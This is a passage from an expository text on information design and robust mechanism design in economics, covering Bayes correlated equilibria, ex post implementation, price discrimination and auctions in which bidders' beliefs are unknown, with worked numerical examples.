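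The range shrinks if the economist is sure that the firm has some information of its own. Suppose that it has a signal that is correct with probability 0.8 in either state, and let x = 0.5. Both the signal and the state are good with probability 0.4, and the signal is good but the state bad with probability 0.1. Without further news, the firm invests whenever the signal is good. Investment is lowest when further news persuades the firm to stay out as often as possible. The firm follows a recommendation to stay out if, among the cases in which it is given, the bad state is at least half as likely as the good one. After a good signal, the recommendation can therefore be given in all the bad cases (0.1) and in good cases with probability up to 0.2, so the firm still invests with probability 0.2. Investment is highest when the firm invests after every good signal (0.5) and, after a bad signal,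 in all the good cases (0.1) and as many bad ones as it will accept (0.05), for a total of 0.65.

| Accuracy of the firm's signal | Investment if it learns nothing more | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.725 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A signal with accuracy 0.6 makes no difference because the firm would stay out whatever the signal was. In general, a signal of accuracy q matters only if q exceeds 1/(1 + x). The probability of investment is then at least the larger of zero and ½[q − (1 − q)/x], and at most ½[1 + (1 − q)(1 + x)].

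The firm's payoff is easier to predict than its behaviour. With a signal of accuracy 0.8, it can follow the signal, ignore any other information, and earn 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1. Its payoff is therefore at least 0.1 under every information structure that includes the signal, and at most the 0.25 it would earn if it knew the state.

With several players, it is less obvious what "more information" means. Bergemann and Morris define an order on information structures called individual sufficiency. One structure is individually sufficient for another if the two can be combined so that, once a player knows his signal in the first, his signal in the second adds nothing to what he knows about the state and the others' signals in the first. This holds exactly when the first structure has a smaller or equal set of Bayes correlated equilibria in every game. More information usually lets players do things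 they could not do before and gives them more reasons to refuse a recommendation. Only the second effect remains here, since Bayes correlated equilibrium already allows players any extra information.

### Two firms, and many

Suppose two firms face the investment decision with x = 0.5, and neither has a signal of its own. If each firm gains an extra 0.1 when both invest, the highest probability with which each can invest rises from 0.75 to 0.83. To reach this maximum, both must receive the same recommendation, so that each expects the other to invest when it does. Both always invest in the good state, and they invest together two thirds of the time in the bad state. If each firm instead loses 0.1 when both invest, the maximum is 0.70. Both still always invest in the good state, but they must never invest together in the bad state. In that state, each invests with probability 0.4 on a private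 recommendation, without knowing whether the other has received the same one. Public announcements alone cannot produce this outcome.

Bergemann and Morris work out the predictions for a large class of games that economists often use. There are very many players, and each one's best action is a linear function of what she expects the state θ and the average action A to be:

aᵢ = r E[A] + s E[θ] + k, with r < 1.

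The state and the equilibrium actions are normally distributed. Averaging both sides of the best-response equation shows that the mean action is (k + s E[θ])/(1 − r) under every information structure.

The spread of the actions does depend on information, but only within limits. Let ρ be the correlation between two players' actions, κ the correlation between an action and the state, and σ_a and σ_θ the standard deviations of an action and the state. If a player's recommended action goes up by 1, her best reply must also go up by 1. Her forecast of the average action rises by ρ, and her forecast of the state rises by κσ_θ/σ_a. So 1 = rρ + sκσ_θ/σ_a, which gives

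σ_a = sκσ_θ/(1 − rρ).

The only other restrictions are that κ has the same sign as s and that κ² ≤ ρ. The second holds because actions that are all correlated with the state must also be correlated with one another.

For example, suppose that producers sell at a price of θ − 4A, where θ is demand and A is average output, and that producing a units costs a²/2. Each producer's best output is the price she expects, so r = −4, s = 1 and k = 0. If demand has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, average output per producer is 2 whatever the producers know. If they all know θ, the standard deviation of each producer's output is 1/5 = 0.2. The largest standard deviation possible under any information is 0.25, which occurs when ρ = 1/4 and κ = 1/2. Partly informed producers can vary their output more than fully informed ones because they still respond to demand, but their outputs are less correlated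 with each other.

Private shocks can widen the range much further. *Information and Volatility* (2015), by Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, studies people who each face a shared shock and a private one. In the simplest case, described in Bergemann and Morris's survey, each person sets her action equal to her best estimate of the sum. Suppose the shared shock has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the private shocks a standard deviation of 1. If everyone knows her own total, the private shocks cancel out in the average action, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. But if each person sees only a signal that blends the two shocks in the wrong proportions, she can respond to a small shared shock as if it were a large private one, and the standard deviation of the average action can reach 0.55. An economist who doesn't know what people know therefore cannot conclude from an economy's fluctuations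 that large shared shocks are hitting it.

### How much a seller's information can change

In *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015), Bergemann, Brooks and Morris apply the method to a monopolist who may know something about each customer. The monopolist is the only player, the price is her action, and the customer's value is the state. Her information divides customers into segments, and she sets the most profitable price for each.

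Customers never buy at a loss, so their surplus is at least zero. The seller can always ignore what she knows and charge everyone the same price, so her profit is at least what she earns from the best single price. Customers and the seller together cannot receive more than the total value of the goods. These three bounds enclose a triangle, and the theorem is that every point in it is the outcome of some segmentation.

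Bergemann and Morris illustrate it with customers whose values are 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, and goods that cost nothing to make. The best single price is 2, with a profit of 4/3 per customer and a consumer surplus of 1/3. The total value is 2. Now divide the customers like this:

| Segment | Share of customers | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Prices that are equally good for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
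| First | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Second | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 or 3 |
| Third | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The seller earns 4/3 whichever of these prices she charges. If she picks the lowest in each segment, everybody buys and consumers get 2/3. If she picks the highest, consumers get nothing and many of them don't buy. A seller who knows every customer's value charges each of them that value and earns 2. These three outcomes are the corners of the triangle, and mixtures of them give every other point in it.

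If the economist assumes that the seller knows nothing about individual customers, she predicts a consumer surplus of exactly 1/3. If she assumes nothing about the seller's information, she can say only that the surplus lies between 0 and 2/3. Price discrimination can therefore help or hurt consumers, depending on what the seller knows.

Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, vary what bidders know about their own values and find every possible combination of revenue and consumer surplus in an auction that gives the good to the bidder with the highest expected value. Consider a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If they know their values, revenue and consumer surplus both average 1/3. If they know nothing, both bid 1/2, so revenue is 1/2 and the bidders gain nothing. The best combinations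 come from telling bidders their exact value if it is on one side of a cutoff, and otherwise only that it is on the other side. To maximize revenue, the information should lump high values together, because this makes the top bidders compete harder. The lump should contain about two bidders on average, however many there are in the auction.

The same method puts a floor under the revenue of a first-price auction, and later work chooses mechanisms by floors of this kind.

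### Learning from data without assuming what people knew

An economist can also use the obedience conditions to find which payoffs are consistent with observed behaviour. Suppose she sees many firms like the one above investing in 64% of good states and 16% of bad ones, and wants to estimate x, which may now be larger than 1. How much she learns depends on what she assumes about the firms' information.

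She might assume that each firm receives a signal t between 0 and 1, with density 2t in the good state and 2(1 − t) in the bad one. A firm with signal t then believes the state is good with probability t, and invests if t is at least 1/(1 + x). It would invest in the good state with probability 1 − 1/(1 + x)², which is 64% only if x = 2/3. The cutoff is then 0.6, so the predicted probability of investing in the bad state is (1 − 0.6)² = 16%, which also fits.

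If she assumes nothing about information, obedience gives her two inequalities. Firms that invest must not prefer to stay out, so x ≥ 0.16/0.64 = 0.25. Firms that stay out must not prefer to invest, so x ≤ 0.84/0.36 = 2.33. An intermediate assumption is that each firm has a signal that is right 75% of the time and may know more. The lower bound does not change, but the upper bound falls to 0.82, because a firm with a higher x would have followed its good signals more often.

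| Assumption about information | Values of x consistent with the data |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 to 2.33 |
| At least a signal with accuracy 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.82 |
| Exactly the signal t | 0.67 |

The single number in the last row is reliable only if the assumption about the signal is correct, even though it looks the most informative. That assumption can't be checked against the data here because the other rows fit them equally well.

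Empirical economists have applied this idea to auctions and market entry. In *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani (2017) study bids from auctions in which the bidders may have known more than the researcher assumes. By the equivalence theorem, a candidate distribution of values is consistent with the data if some joint distribution of values and bids satisfies obedience and reproduces the observed bids. The researcher can check this with a linear program. In *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2017) apply the same approach to firms that enter or leave a market, so the researcher does not have to decide whether a firm knew its rival's costs when it entered.

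A researcher can also test what the players knew, because more information always shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria. If the data fit the predictions that assume no baseline signal but not those that assume a particular signal, the players probably didn't have that signal. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) uses this fact to build a statistical test. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) proves a similar equivalence theorem with rational expectations equilibrium in place of Bayes Nash equilibrium. In a rational expectations equilibrium, players also take account of what the others' choices reveal.

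Data can leave even basic questions open, such as whether the players want to match one another or do the opposite. Bergemann and Morris show that in the linear games above, the averages, spreads and correlations of actions and states are consistent with any value of r below 1. The producers whose output has a standard deviation of 0.25 might have r = −4 and s = 1, or they might have r = 0, s = 0.5 and k = −3 and ignore one another. To find out, the researcher has to assume something about the players' information.

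### What these predictions still assume

The economist must still know the payoffs and the probabilities of the states, except for any she is estimating. She must also assume that the players share a common prior. Without this assumption, every pair (p_B, p_G) would be possible in the investment example, including investing only in bad states. A firm that is convinced the state is good will invest, and one that is convinced it is bad will stay out, but these beliefs need not be right on average. Bergemann and Morris describe their approach as permissive about information but less so about priors.

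The theorem also assumes that players are in equilibrium. It covers every equilibrium of every information structure but does not determine which one they will play. The bounds still hold, because the lowest payoff in the linear program is the lowest over both information structures and equilibria. But someone who chooses the information herself cannot rely on a particular outcome if equilibria with different outcomes are possible.

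Suppose two firms each get 0.5 if both invest, and a firm that invests alone loses 1. There is a 1% chance of a special state, known only to firm 1, in which investing gives it 0.5 whatever firm 2 does. Both firms always investing is an equilibrium without any extra information. But if the firms will play the equilibrium with the least investment, a designer has to build up investment step by step with signals. Firm 1 invests in the special state. Firm 2 will invest on a signal that makes it at least 2/3 likely that firm 1 is investing, so the signal can cover the special state and other cases half as likely. Firm 1 will invest in those cases on a signal that also covers new cases half as likely as those, and so on. These cases have probabilities 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%. As Bergemann and Morris explain, no information structure can guarantee more than that. *Incomplete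 Information Robustness* (2025) studies the related question of which equilibria survive in all nearby games with private information. It uses a narrower form of Bayes correlated equilibrium, in which a recommendation gives a player no new information about the state or the others' signals.

Recommendations alone may also be the wrong information to give. Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *What it is to Obey* that a designer can safely restrict herself to obedient recommendations in every game with uncertain fundamentals only if she assumes that the players will choose her favourite equilibrium. In his example, each of two players has a target action. One of them, chosen at random, always does best by hitting his target. The other wants to hit his own target if the first does and to miss it otherwise. If the designer tells them only their targets, neither knows his role, and they may both hit their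 targets or both miss them. If she also tells them their roles, the first player hits his target, so does the second, and this is the only equilibrium. When the fundamentals are certain, a designer who judges by the worst equilibrium can also safely restrict herself to recommendations.

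## Rules that work whatever the players believe about each other

When the players' beliefs about each other are unknown, an economist studying a given game can only put bounds on what they will do, but a designer can look for a game whose outcome does not depend on those beliefs, such as one with an ex post equilibrium. In their 2005 paper, Bergemann and Morris asked whether a designer who knows nothing about beliefs needs such an equilibrium, or whether a weaker condition would be enough.

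### Payoff types and belief types

In their model, a player's type consists of her payoff type θᵢ and a belief type, which is her probability distribution over the other players' types. Everyone knows which payoff types are possible and how they determine payoffs, but the designer assumes nothing about belief types.

A type space lists the types players may have, with a belief for each. The standard model uses a small one, with a single belief for each payoff type. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, credit Harsanyi with the insight that assuming less common knowledge means working with a larger type space.

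The designer wants to implement a social choice rule, which lists the acceptable outcomes for each combination of payoff types. She can do so on a given type space if some mechanism has a Bayes Nash equilibrium that always leads to an acceptable outcome. She may use a different mechanism for each type space, so she can tailor side bets to the players' beliefs.

Ex post implementation allows her only one mechanism, f, in which players report just their payoff types. It requires

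uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ)

for every player i, every combination θ of true payoff types and every false report θ′ᵢ. In other words, honesty must be an ex post equilibrium.

A mechanism that satisfies these inequalities works on every type space, because if honesty is best against each combination of the others' payoff types, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities a player attaches to them. The converse is less obvious, because the designer could use different bets for each type space.

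### A type space in which bets are useless

Suppose the rule allows exactly one outcome f(θ), including payments, for each combination θ of payoff types. For any player i and any combination θ₋ᵢ of the others' payoff types, there is a type space in which player i is sure that the others have θ₋ᵢ, whatever her own payoff type is. If her payoff type is θᵢ, she is honest there only if she likes f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) at least as much as f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) for every θ′ᵢ, which is the ex post inequality at θ₋ᵢ. A rule that works on all type spaces therefore satisfies all the ex post inequalities.

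The argument also covers rules that fix a decision but leave the payments open. All of player i's types hold the same belief here, so the designer cannot use side bets to tell them apart, just as with independent values. In an earlier version, Bergemann and Morris explain that, in general, a designer with unrestricted payments can get players to reveal their beliefs, and the only difficulty left is separating types that have the same beliefs but different payoff types. The payments that separate player i's types on this type space satisfy the ex post inequalities at θ₋ᵢ. The designer can find these payments separately for each player and each combination θ₋ᵢ, then combine them into a single mechanism.

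In a separable environment, a designer can carry out a rule on every type space exactly when she can carry it out in ex post equilibrium. An outcome in such an environment consists of a common part, such as who gets the good, and a private part for each player, such as her payment. Each player must care only about the common part and her own private part, and the rule must fix the common part and restrict each private part independently of the others.

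The environment is not separable if payments must add up to zero, because what one player pays limits what the others can receive. Payments that give player 1 the right incentives may leave the wrong amount for player 2, and Bergemann and Morris show that the equivalence can fail.

It can also fail without money. In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) recall an example from their earlier paper with two players who each have two payoff types. Here is another of that kind. A patient either wants treatment or does not, and a clinic knows which of two drugs, A or B, would work for her. If she wants treatment, the right drug is worth 3 to her, the wrong one −1 and no drug 0. If she does not, either drug is worth −1 to her and no drug 0. The clinic gets a payoff of 1 if she takes the wrong drug and 0 otherwise. The rule allows either drug if she wants treatment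 and only no drug if she does not.

A patient who wants treatment can always get 0 by denying it, so an ex post mechanism has to give her the right drug every time. It would have to learn which drug is right from the clinic, but the clinic earns 1 by naming the wrong one, so no ex post mechanism can carry out the rule. The designer can instead let the patient choose. If she thinks A is right with probability p, she expects 4p − 1 from A and 3 − 4p from B, and the larger of these is always at least 1. Whatever she believes, she prefers choosing a drug to denying that she wants treatment, so this works on every type space. The outcome depends on her belief about the clinic's information, and an ex post mechanism ignores beliefs. If the rule also accepted a coin toss between the drugs, the equivalence would be restored, because a fair coin gives her 1 on average whichever drug works.

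The equivalence proof relies on players who are certain about each other. Real bidders may never be, but in most cases the designer gains nothing from their doubts. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Supplement to "Robust Mechanism Design"*, consider only common priors that give every combination of payoff types a positive probability. If players' payoffs are linear in money, the equivalence still holds, because these priors can come arbitrarily close to certainty.

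The supplement also shows that a small change in preferences breaks this version of the result. Player 1 has two payoff types, and for one of player 2's three payoff types, each type of player 1 gets 1 more from the decision meant for her other type. The designer can compensate player 1 with a reward y, which is worth y to her first type and y + y² to her second. For truthful reporting to be ex post optimal, the first type needs a larger reward for reporting "first" and the second needs a larger reward for reporting "second", and both cannot hold at once.

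Now let player 2's two other payoff types have a small probability ε each, and let the designer pay rewards only when player 2 has one of them. A report of "first" earns 3/ε or 5/ε, depending on which of the two it is, and a report of "second" earns 1/ε or 6/ε. The first type reports honestly because "first" earns 8 on average and "second" earns 7. The second type also reports honestly because it likes unequal rewards. The scheme works for every positive ε, but the rewards run from 100 to 600 when ε is 0.01 and grow without limit as ε shrinks.

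### Selling a good when every bidder's information matters

Suppose N bidders want one good, and bidder i's value is

θᵢ + γ × (sum of the others' θ),

where each θ is between 0 and 1. For example, θᵢ could be an oil company's own estimate of what lies under a tract, and γ the weight it would give to each rival's estimate. Two bidders' values differ by (1 − γ)(θᵢ − θⱼ), so if γ is below 1, efficiency requires the good to go to the bidder with the highest θ.

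A generalised second-price auction achieves this. Each bidder reports her θ, and the highest wins and pays

(highest θ among the others) + γ × (sum of the others' θ).

The winner pays what the good would be worth to her if her own θ had just tied with the next highest. As in the ordinary second-price auction, her report decides whether she wins but not what she pays.

If γ = 1/2, θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = 0.4, the two bidders' values are 1.0 and 0.8. Bidder 1 wins and pays 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Bidder 2 could win only by reporting more than 0.8, and would then pay 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for something worth 0.8 to him, so neither bidder regrets reporting honestly.

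Honesty is an ex post equilibrium here but not a dominant strategy. Suppose θ₁ = 0.6 and θ₂ = 0.2, but bidder 2 reports 0.5. If bidder 1 is honest, she wins the good at a price of 0.75, although it is worth only 0.7 to her.

No payments can make the efficient rule work if γ is above 1. Let γ = 2 and θ₂ = 0.5. Bidder 1 should then get the good only if θ₁ is below 0.5. The extra amount p she pays for winning can depend only on bidder 2's report. If θ₁ = 0.4, her value is 1.4, so she accepts the good only if p is at most 1.4. If θ₁ = 0.6, her value is 1.6, so she is content to lose only if p is at least 1.6. No p satisfies both, so the condition for ex post implementation is that γ is at most 1. The seller must know γ, because it enters the price, but she doesn't need to know anything about beliefs.

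### When every equilibrium has to be right

The equivalence guarantees only that at least one equilibrium has acceptable outcomes. Robust full implementation requires the right outcome in every equilibrium on every type space. Bergemann and Morris show that this holds exactly when the reports left after repeatedly deleting those that are never a best reply always lead to the right outcome. The deletion procedure places no restriction on beliefs about payoff types.

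One of their examples is a public good, such as a park. In a version with two players, a park of size x costs x²/2 and is worth (θ₁ + γθ₂)x to player 1 and (θ₂ + γθ₁)x to player 2. The best size is (1 + γ)(θ₁ + θ₂). The designer builds the size that is best for the reported types r₁ and r₂ and charges player 1 the amount (1 + γ)(γr₁r₂ + r₁²/2). Her payoff is then 1 + γ times

(θ₁ + γθ₂)(r₁ + r₂) − γr₁r₂ − r₁²/2,

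which is largest at

r₁ = θ₁ + γ(θ₂ − r₂).

If player 2 reports his type honestly, player 1 should do the same, for any γ of zero or more. If he understates his type by 0.4, she should overstate hers by 0.4γ to make up for it.

Let γ = 1/2. Types and reports lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can misreport by more than 1. A rational player never misreports by more than 1/2, the most she would need to offset the other's misreport. If both know this, neither misreports by more than 1/4. Each further round of this reasoning halves the limit, until only honest reports remain.

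With N players, the others' misreports can all point the same way, so each round multiplies the largest surviving misreport by |γ|(N − 1).

| Rounds of deletion | 2 players, γ = 1/2 | 3 players, γ = 0.4 | 3 players, γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1 |

The process ends in honesty only if |γ| is below 1/(N − 1). This is a case of Bergemann and Morris's contraction property, which requires that, for any pattern of possible misreports, at least one player has a misreport too large for the others' misreports to justify. If the weights differ between players, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of their absolute values must be below 1. For two players, the product of the two absolute values must be below 1, so one player can give the other's information a weight of 2 if the other gives hers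 a positive weight below 1/2.

Robust full implementation is possible if the contraction property holds and players have strict ex post incentives, meaning that a false report always makes a player worse off. If every change in a player's type can change the outcome, both conditions are also necessary, even with a more complicated mechanism.

The case of three players with γ = 1/2 shows why. Suppose each player with type θ is sure that both others have type 1 − θ. A unit of park is then worth θ + ½ × 2(1 − θ) = 1 to her, whatever θ is. Every type ranks all outcomes the same way, so no mechanism can delete a message for one type without deleting it for all.

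In the auction, the ordinary payments do not give strict incentives, because a small lie usually changes neither the winner nor the price. Bergemann and Morris therefore let the seller, with a small probability, allocate the good by a lottery in which a bidder's chance rises with her report. Robust full implementation is then possible if γ is below 1/(N − 1). With ten bidders, γ must be below 1/9, although an equilibrium with honest reports exists for any γ up to 1.

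How severe this limit is depends on how strongly values are linked. Bergemann and Morris derive γ for two players who each see a noisy signal of a shared component plus a private one. If the two components and the noise all have the same variance, γ is 1/5. As the private component shrinks, γ approaches 1. They credit Ilya Segal with the objection that this derivation assumes everyone knows how the signals are distributed, while the robust approach assumes that nobody knows the players' beliefs. They reply that players might receive further information about one another's signals without changing the value they would infer from all the signals together, but they call this story "admittedly stark".

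The limit also depends on beliefs that no common prior allows. In the three-player example, a player with type 0.8 is sure that the others have 0.2, and a player with type 0.2 is sure that the others have 0.8. If the player with type 0.8 is right, the other two both have type 0.2, and each is wrong about the other. Bergemann and Morris report that if the designer considers only type spaces with a common prior, every equilibrium gives the right outcome for any γ between 0 and 1. A designer who trusts the common prior assumption therefore has much less to fear from positive links between values than the 1/(N − 1) condition implies. When γ is negative, however, one player's overstatement encourages the others to overstate, and if the contraction property fails, there is a bad equilibrium even with a common prior.

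### More than one piece of private information

So far, a single number has described what each player knows. Suppose instead that bidder 1 knows two numbers, a and b. Her value is a + b, and bidder 2's value is c + b/2, where c is known to be 0.6. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, bidder 1's value is 0.8 and bidder 2's is 0.7, so bidder 1 should get the good. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, bidder 1's value is still 0.8, but bidder 2's is 0.9, so he should get it.

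Bidder 1's value is 0.8 in both cases, so her preferences are the same and she will report whichever pair (a, b) gives her the better outcome. The seller can therefore treat the two cases differently only if she is indifferent between winning and losing. The same is true when her value is 0.9, since she should win with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5 but lose with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. No single price makes her indifferent at both values, so the efficient rule cannot be implemented ex post.

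Giving up efficiency usually does not help. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) consider players who can make payments, who each have several pieces of information, and whose values depend on one another's information. They prove that for generic payoffs, meaning nearly all, the only deterministic rules that can be implemented ex post are constant, choosing the same outcome whatever the players know.

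The reason is that both players must be indifferent wherever the decision changes. Suppose the designer chooses between building and not building. At any combination of signals where the decision switches, each player must be indifferent between the two outcomes, given a payment for each outcome that can depend only on the other player's signals. With one signal each, the designer has enough freedom to set payments that make both players indifferent at the same combinations of signals. With several signals each, as Jehiel and colleagues show, the rates at which one signal substitutes for another have to match across players. This gives a system of differential equations that generic payoffs do not satisfy.

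Some economically natural payoffs are exceptions. Bergemann and Morris mention auctions in which bidders who don't get the good don't care who does, payoffs with a separable structure, and a symmetric public good with two dimensions. Players with identical interests are another exception, because an efficient rule gives them all what they want if they are honest, but this is the case γ = 1, so robust full implementation fails. The theorem is therefore less damaging in applications than the word "generic" suggests, but a designer has to check that her problem has one of these structures.

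### Knowing something about beliefs

Designers may have some idea of what players believe. In 2012, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu considered a designer who knows beliefs well but not perfectly, and so needs incentives that hold for every belief close to a given one. They again found that when each player has several pieces of information, no well-behaved rule that responds to what the players know provides such incentives for generic payoffs.

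If types vary continuously, a player is honest only if a very small lie brings her no gain on average. Suppose this average is zero for every belief close to the given one. Then moving a little probability from one combination of the others' types to another does not change the average, so the gain must be the same for every combination. Since the average is zero, the gain is zero for each combination, which is again the ex post condition.

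Ollár and Penta's *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions* (2025) uses a different kind of partial knowledge, in which the designer lists the beliefs she considers possible for each payoff type. Bergemann and Morris's approach corresponds to listing all beliefs, and the standard approach to listing only one. Ollár and Penta call payments canonical if they make the gain from a very small lie zero ex post. They show that any payments that work for all the listed beliefs consist of the canonical payments plus a term for which the effect of a very small lie averages zero under each of those beliefs. This term cannot improve a player's incentives if her list of beliefs is the same for all her types, but it can improve them a great deal if her beliefs change with her type in a known way.

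Suppose a designer wants to supply 1 − θ units of a service to a person who values each unit at θ, so that those who value it least get the most. This is impossible without information about beliefs, because any payment that gets a person with a low θ to take the larger amount also gets a person with a high θ to take it. The canonical payment to someone who reports r is r²/2. Her payoff is then θ(1 − r) + r²/2, which is lowest when she reports truthfully (r = θ).

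Suppose the designer also knows that a person of type θ expects another person's type to be 1/4 + θ/2 on average. The designer can then add a payment of 4rs − r − r² to a person who reports r, where s is the other person's report. If the other person is honest, a person of type θ expects this payment to be 2rθ − r², which makes her total expected payoff θ + rθ − r²/2. This is largest at r = θ, so honesty is now best. The designer needs to know nothing about the distribution of types beyond that average.

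Ollár and Penta prove that information of this kind is enough to make any rule incentive compatible, as long as the expected average never stays constant over a range of types. But unlike in Cremer and McLean's auctions, the designer usually cannot take the whole surplus. Players keep some of it unless she knows every type's exact belief, and they keep less as her lists of beliefs get shorter.

The designer needs to know the average precisely. If people expect the average to be 0.05 higher than she thinks, a person of type θ in the example overstates θ by 0.2. Larger stakes reduce this error, but never below 0.1. Ollár and Penta's approach is therefore better suited to a designer who has good data on one feature of beliefs than to one who has a rough idea of all of them.

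The same sort of information can also remove unwanted equilibria. In *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, Ollár and Penta (2017) show that incentive-compatible payments lead to a single outcome if each player's best report depends only weakly on the others' reports. They use information about averages to weaken that dependence.

In the park example, suppose the designer knows that player 1's expectation of player 2's type is μ. The designer can replace γr₁r₂ in player 1's payment with γr₁μ. Player 1's best report is then θ₁ plus γ times the difference between her expectation of θ₂ and μ. That difference is zero, so she reports θ₁ whatever she thinks player 2 will report. If the designer does the same for player 2, honest reporting is the only outcome, however large γ is. But if player 1's expectation is actually 0.1 higher than μ, she overstates her type by 0.1γ.

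## Auctions when bidders' beliefs about each other are unknown

Bergemann and Morris's equivalence applies to a designer who has already decided which outcomes are acceptable. A seller who wants as much money as possible has not, and she will let the price depend on the bidders' beliefs if that allows her to charge more. Dropping assumptions about beliefs might therefore lead her to a more complicated auction, in which she asks bidders for their values, their beliefs about each other, their beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. In practice, theorists who dropped these assumptions moved to simpler auctions with dominant strategies. In *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, first circulated in 2004, Chung and Ely (2007) asked when that is the right response.

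The seller trusts her estimate of the joint distribution of the bidders' values, perhaps because she has data from similar auctions. Each bidder knows her own value, but the seller knows nothing about what bidders believe about each other. The bidders may know more than the seller does, or they may be wrong. The seller judges an auction by its lowest expected revenue over all the beliefs the bidders might hold.

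### Two bidders with two possible values

Suppose two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2. Both values are 1 with probability 3/8, both are 2 with probability 3/8, and each of the two unequal pairs has probability 1/8. The higher value has an expected value of 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 2 = 1.625.

If the bidders' beliefs follow this distribution and the seller knows it, she can collect all 1.625 with a side bet like the one for Myerson's table. The winner pays her full value, and a bidder who reports 1 also receives 1/16 if her rival reports 1 and pays 3/16 if he reports 2. But if bidders with value 1 instead think the rival is equally likely to have 1 or 2, they expect to lose 1/16 and don't take part. The seller then earns at most 2 × 5/8 = 1.25.

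The best dominant-strategy auction earns 1.5 whatever the bidders believe:

| Reports | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Coin toss | 1 |
| One 1, one 2 | The bidder who reports 2 | 1.5 |
| Both 2 | Coin toss | 2 |

The seller can charge a bidder with value 2 at most 1.5 when the rival has value 1, because the bidder could instead report 1 and win half the time at a price of 1, for an expected gain of 0.5. Expected revenue is 3/8 × 1 + 1/4 × 1.5 + 3/8 × 2 = 1.5.

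### Beliefs that hold every auction to 1.5

Chung and Ely find one set of beliefs under which no mechanism does better. In this example, a bidder with value 1 must think her rival is equally likely to have value 1 or 2, and a bidder with value 2 must think her rival has value 1 with probability 1/4 and value 2 with probability 3/4.

Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it. For one of the bidders, let p₁₂ be the probability that she wins and t₁₂ her expected payment when her value is 1 and her rival's is 2, and so on for the other pairs. She takes part with value 1 only if

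½(p₁₁ − t₁₁) + ½(p₁₂ − t₁₂) ≥ 0.

With value 2, she doesn't imitate a bidder with value 1 only if

¼(2p₂₁ − t₂₁) + ¾(2p₂₂ − t₂₂) ≥ ¼(2p₁₁ − t₁₁) + ¾(2p₁₂ − t₁₂).

Adding the first inequality to half of the second and moving the payments to one side gives

⅜t₁₁ + ⅛t₁₂ + ⅛t₂₁ + ⅜t₂₂ ≤ ¼p₁₁ − ¼p₁₂ + ¼p₂₁ + ¾p₂₂.

The left side is the seller's expected revenue from this bidder, computed with the seller's own probabilities. Adding the same inequality for the other bidder gives a bound on total expected revenue. Since there is only one good, the winning probabilities for each pair of values sum to at most 1. The pair with two low values contributes at most ¼, the two unequal pairs at most ¼ each, and the pair with two high values at most ¾, for a total of at most 1.5. Any mechanism's worst case is at most what it earns under these beliefs, so no mechanism guarantees more than the dominant-strategy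 auction.

With these beliefs, the seller cannot profit by betting with the bidders. A bidder with value 1 gives a higher probability than the seller does to the rival having value 2. Suppose she pays the seller x if the rival has value 1 and receives x if he has value 2. She expects to break even, while the seller, who gives probability 3/4 to the rival having value 1, expects to gain x/2. But a bidder with value 2 would expect to gain x/2 from the same bet, so the seller must give her x/2 more to make her report her value truthfully. The two values are equally likely, so the gain and the loss cancel. They also cancel if the bet is reversed. A bidder with value 2 would then expect to lose x/2 on the bet if she claimed to have value 1, so the seller can charge her x/2 more, but the seller expects to lose x/2 to a bidder with value 1.

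*Essays on Mechanism Design* (Li, 2017) gives a recipe for finding such beliefs, in a chapter written with Yi-Chun Chen. In a dominant-strategy auction, each constraint on a bidder must hold separately for each value of her rival. The multiplier on a constraint is the rate at which the seller's best revenue would rise if she could relax it slightly. For example, if the seller could make a bidder with value 1 accept a small loss when the rival also has value 1, she could raise the price for that bidder. This case has probability 3/8. She could also raise the price for a bidder with value 2 who faces the same rival, because imitating a bidder with value 1 would become less attractive. This case has probability 1/8, so the multiplier is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2.

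| Constraint | Multiplier if rival has 1 | Multiplier if rival has 2 | Sum | Worst belief about the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bidder with value 1 takes part | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| A bidder with value 2 does not report 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | (1/4, 3/4) |

Dividing each row of multipliers by its sum gives the beliefs that are worst for the seller. A seller who doesn't know the bidders' beliefs must satisfy the constraints for every value of the rival, while one who knows them needs to satisfy only the average of the constraints, weighted by the bidder's belief. Averaging normally helps her because she can offset a violation at one rival value with slack at another, but she gains nothing from this if the weights are proportional to the multipliers. The row sums, 1 and 1/2, are the weights in the proof above.

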